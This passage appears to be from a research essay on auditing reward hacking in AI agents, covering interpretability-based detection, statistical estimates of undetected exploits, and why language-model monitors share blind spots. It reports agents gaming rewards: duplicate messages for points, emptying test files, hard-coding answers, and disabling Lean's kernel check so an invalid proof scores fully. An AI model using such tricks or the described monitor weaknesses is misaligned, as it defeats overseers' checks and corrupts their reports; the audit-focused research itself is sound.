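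Researchers can also search a model's activations. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. In that study, an agent earned 0.02 points of training reward for each message it sent during certain phases of a game. One feature showed that the agent had begun to send duplicate messages. While checking this by hand, the researchers noticed that it also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Only the duplicate messages are an exploit by effect, much as with the goblins inside and outside ChatGPT's Nerdy personality.

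The features don't depend on a list of exploits, though people have to interpret them. Other methods rely on labels. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) sorts a model's internal states into clusters. When the researchers supplied labels for the type of exploit, two known tricks, ending the program early and bypassing an equality check, formed separate clusters. The hack-related clusters contained about 97% of the text labelled as hacking, but clustering based on known labels may not separate an exploit that nobody has labelled. Jiang and colleagues found a similar weakness in some of the detectors they trained on activations. Their first labels had missed the attempts that emptied test files, and these detectors usually rated those attempts as less suspicious than honest failures.

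### Exploits that fool the stronger scorer

If an exploit also passes the stronger scorer, the audit will count it as real success. This can happen even with formal proofs, which are about the strictest check available. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof. The verifier ran separately from the agent and rebuilt the whole project from scratch. But the agent's submission included a setting that turned off the kernel's check, so an invalid proof received the full reward of 1.00.

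An auditor who repeated that rebuild would have confirmed the result. Running Lean with settings that the agent can't change would expose this trick, but somebody has to realise that the settings matter. A planted exploit doesn't solve the problem either, because the person who plants it already knows how it works.

The audit will therefore probably undercount exploits, even with a large sample. It is less clear whether it will overstate or understate the share that are familiar. People tend to build stronger scorers to resist tricks they already know, which would leave mostly unfamiliar exploits undetected. But copying a solution is a very familiar exploit, and it passes every test of the final answer.

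Using several scorers with different weaknesses should leave fewer exploits undetected. For example, held-out tests miss a copied solution that would appear in a download log, but the log wouldn't show that a function has the answers written into it. The auditor can also use the overlap between the exploits each scorer finds to estimate how many they all missed.

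## Estimating how many exploits remain unseen

When two detectors check the same trajectories separately, the overlap between their findings gives a clue to how much both missed. Suppose detector A finds 60 exploits, detector B finds 50, and 30 of them are the same. B caught 30 of A's 60, which suggests that B catches about half of all exploits. Since B found 50, there should be about 100 in total. The formula is

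estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100.

Together the detectors found 80 different exploits, so about 20 remain unseen. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of wild animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry marks. Related methods estimate how many kinds of thing remain unseen from the number seen only once or twice. No published study appears to have applied either approach to reward hacking, so most of the exploit counts below are invented.

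The overlap formula assumes that the set of exploits stays the same during the search, which is easy to ensure with stored trajectories. It also assumes that every exploit is equally easy to catch and that the detectors work independently, so that B is equally likely to catch an exploit whether or not A caught it.

False alarms have to be removed too. If A also flags 20 honest runs and nobody notices, the estimate rises to 80 × 50 / 30, or about 133. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that ecologists have the same problem when they identify animals from genetic samples. Misreading a sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again, which inflates the estimate.

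### Counting defects in software

Software engineers have used the method since the 1970s. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces it to Mills, who proposed in 1972 that developers plant artificial defects in a program and measure what share the testers find. Critics objected that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. In 1973 Basin replaced the planted defects with a second tester, and in the early 1990s Eick and colleagues extended the method to inspections, in which several people check a design for mistakes.

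Eick and colleagues didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. That is a weak check, because the inspectors couldn't know about defects they had all missed.

Briand and colleagues tested the estimation method on inspections in which professionals at NASA checked requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. They calculated how many defects the method would have estimated for teams of two to six inspectors. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to recommend, and the best version for three inspectors was typically 27% too low.

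For larger teams, they recommended the jackknife, a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), found that most evaluations made the same recommendation.

### When both detectors miss the same kind of exploit

Unfamiliar exploits could make the estimate much too low. Suppose there are 100 familiar exploits, which each detector catches with probability 0.6, and 100 unfamiliar ones, which each catches with probability 0.1. On average, each detector finds 60 familiar and 10 unfamiliar exploits, for a total of 70. The two detectors have 37 finds in common, of which 36 are familiar (100 × 0.6 × 0.6) and 1 is unfamiliar (100 × 0.1 × 0.1). The estimate is 70 × 70 / 37, or about 132, when the true total is 200.

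The detectors have found 103 different exploits, so the estimate implies that 29 are missing. In fact 97 are missing, and 81 of those are unfamiliar.

The result depends heavily on the second detector. In the table below, detector A always finds 70 of the same 200 exploits:

| Detector B | Found by B | Found by both | Found by either | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost a copy of A | 70 | 63 | 77 | 78 |
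| Same recalls as A, but independent | 70 | 37 | 103 | 132 |
| Recall of 0.3 on both kinds | 60 | 21 | 109 | 200 |
| Recall of 0.1 on familiar, 0.6 on unfamiliar | 70 | 12 | 128 | 408 |

The estimate in the third row is correct even though detector A still catches familiar exploits six times as often as unfamiliar ones. If the detectors are independent within each kind of exploit, only one of them needs to catch both kinds at the same rate. A random audit would meet this condition if its readers recognised both kinds equally well.

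When both detectors are better at catching familiar exploits, the estimate is too low, but it is still useful as a rough minimum. An estimate of 132 is good evidence that a catalogue of 103 is incomplete. But an estimate of 78 for a catalogue of 77 doesn't show that the catalogue is nearly complete, because two detectors that miss the same exploits would also produce it.

An auditor can try to correct the estimate by sorting the exploits into groups and applying the formula to each group. Briand and colleagues cite a simulation in which grouping defects in this way improved the estimates. In this example, grouping gives 60 × 60 / 36 = 100 familiar exploits and 10 × 10 / 1 = 100 unfamiliar ones, both correct.

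However, the second figure depends on the two detectors having one find in common. If each detector finds exactly 10 of the 100 unfamiliar exploits, there is about a one in three chance that they have no finds in common, and then the formula divides by zero. There is a one in five chance that they have two in common, which halves the estimate to 50.

Chapman's formula, a standard correction for small numbers, adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result. This avoids dividing by zero, but in this example it gives 74 on average, well below 100. Searching ten times as many trajectories would help more, because the expected overlap would then be about 10 and the estimate would typically be off by about 30%.

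More trajectories don't help with exploits that neither detector can catch. Suppose both detectors have a recall of 0.2 on 50 of the 100 unfamiliar exploits and zero on the other 50. Each detector still finds 10, but the expected overlap is now 2, so the formula gives 50, which is only the number of exploits that the detectors had some chance of finding.

### Why another language model adds little

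The easiest way to get a second detector is to use a different language model as a monitor. But the three leading models that Deshpande and colleagues compared on TRACE's synthetic trajectories agreed closely, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81. Repeated runs of the same model agreed about as well, with an average kappa of 0.80.

Close agreement doesn't by itself show that the monitors make the same mistakes, because accurate monitors would also agree. But even the best of these monitors scored only 63%. If two monitors with that score raised no false alarms and missed hacks independently, their kappa would be only about 0.2. By this rough calculation, the monitors must have missed many of the same hacks.

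Language models often make the same mistakes on other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

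Models also make correlated errors when they forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten agents running the same model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Additional models can find more exploits even if the overlap between models' findings is a poor guide to the total. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. An auditor may therefore benefit from running several monitors and investigating every exploit that any of them flags. Keeping only the exploits that most monitors flag could exclude the unusual ones.

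### What a different kind of detector adds

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows how much a different kind of record can help. The experiment tried to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken, including those missing from every log. Two of the logs passed through relay programs, which Theodoro shut down at the same time. With only those two logs, the 95% interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs.

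Theodoro then added a record of the final state of the agents' environment, which didn't pass through the relays. With this record, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the same runs. Another 23 runs had failed integrity checks, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%.

The method failed badly in a simulation where the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that couldn't be seen in the final state. The intervals contained the true number only 19% of the time, compared with about 95% without the extra loss. They were barely wider, so an auditor would have seen no sign of the problem. Unfamiliar exploits could cause the same problem if they tend to get past both a monitor and held-out tests.

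It is still better to pair a monitor with held-out tests than with a second monitor, because held-out tests don't depend on what an exploit looks like. Gabor and colleagues used both a monitor and held-out tests, and their results allow an estimate, though from very small counts. On the unambiguous programming problems, GPT-4.1 flagged all four hard-coded solutions, and two of them passed the visible tests but failed held-out ones. The estimate is 4 × 2 / 2 = 4, so no exploits seem to have gone unseen.

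However, the held-out tests also flagged three solutions that a human reviewer judged to be honest attempts. Each failed only one held-out test, so the reviewer was probably right. But if one of them was an exploit that the reviewer didn't recognise, the estimate would rise to 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. Requiring a person to confirm each finding can therefore reintroduce recognizability bias, even if the detector is free of it.

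People and models may differ enough in what they find for the overlap between them to give a useful estimate of the total. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 as a code reviewer. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged into the main project, and 64.2% of those that people identified only afterwards. If the two groups were the same size, the model would have found 71.9% of all the bugs, but an estimate based on its overlap with the human reviewers would assume 79.6%, making the estimated total only about 10% too low. This is encouraging, but the study covers ordinary bugs rather than reward hacks, and only those that somebody eventually found.

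### Estimating the number of unseen types

An auditor may also want to know how many types of exploit nobody has seen yet. Suppose a sample contains 200 exploits of 25 types, of which 10 appear once and 5 appear twice.

The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next exploit will belong to a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the sample size. With 10 such types in a sample of 200 exploits, the estimate is 10 / 200 = 5%. The reasoning is that if we set aside each exploit in turn, its type is missing from the other 199 in 10 of the 200 cases. This probability is also called the missing mass, because it is the share of all exploits that belong to types not yet seen.

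The missing mass doesn't tell us how many types share that 5%. For this, ecologists use an estimate called Chao1. If S is the number of types seen, n the size of the sample, f₁ the number of types seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, then

estimated types = S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂) = 25 + (199 / 200) × 100 / 10 ≈ 35.

Ecologists treat the result as a minimum because a sample can contain almost no information about extremely rare types. Here, the result suggests that at least about ten types remain unseen.

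Böhme (2018), in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery*, applied these methods to fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on huge numbers of random inputs. Each route through the program's code counts as a species. In the first 12 hours of one test of an image-processing library, a fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 routes came up exactly once. The probability that the next input would take a new route was therefore about 7 in a million.

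The Chao1 estimates were less steady. Böhme's counts give estimates of about 6,370 routes after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 routes and the estimate was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was much too high for a supposed minimum, and the 24-hour estimate was lower than the number of routes the fuzzer later found.

One likely reason is that this fuzzer uses its discoveries to choose which inputs to try next, whereas the methods assume that the frequency of each type stays roughly constant. Böhme found that this problem shrinks as discoveries slow down. Reinforcement learning could cause a worse problem because it reinforces successful exploits, making them more common. An auditor can avoid this by sampling from one saved version of the model, but the estimate then applies only to that version.

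### Counts that a catalogue can't supply

The methods for types require a count of how often each type occurred. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, use the Good-Turing figure to help developers decide when to release software. They warn that it doesn't work on public archives of defects, because people usually report a defect once, no matter how many users encountered it. Lists of exploits that give one example of each trick have the same problem. If the 25 types in the example each had one entry, the estimated missing mass would be 25 / 25, or 100%.

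Even with proper counts, the upper bound holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of samples. An auditor who wants a guarantee for a particular sample has to add a margin.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) provide such a margin in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, an upper limit on the probability that the next run will contain a new kind of failure. A developer can check this limit after every run without weakening the guarantee. They tried the method on real records of coding agents. It is probably the closest existing method to what an exploit audit would need, but it covers failures in general, such as leaked passwords or deleted databases.

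The method requires one rule for deciding whether a run contains a failure and another for deciding whether the failure is new, and both would be hard to write for exploits. If a cataloguer files 8 of the 10 types seen once under familiar headings, the sample is recorded as having 17 types, with 2 seen once and 5 seen twice. The estimated missing mass falls from 5% to 1%, and Chao1 gives a total of 17.4 types, so the catalogue looks almost complete.

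Experts disagree about how to classify things even when they can see them clearly. Böhme cites a study in which specialists were right only 60% of the time about whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee.

The rule for recognising a failure matters even more. Böhme points out that a fuzzer's statistical guarantees cover only errors that the analysis software can identify. Li, Hays and colleagues allow for a cheap, unreliable judge but correct its mistakes using true labels for some of the runs. For exploits, those labels would presumably come from people, who may miss the same strange cases as the judge.

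Suppose the trajectories in the example also contain 300 exploits of 40 other types that nobody recognised. The auditor still counts 200 exploits and 25 types, with 10 types seen once and 5 seen twice, so the estimates remain 5% and 35 types. But 60% of the exploits in the sample belong to types that aren't on the list.
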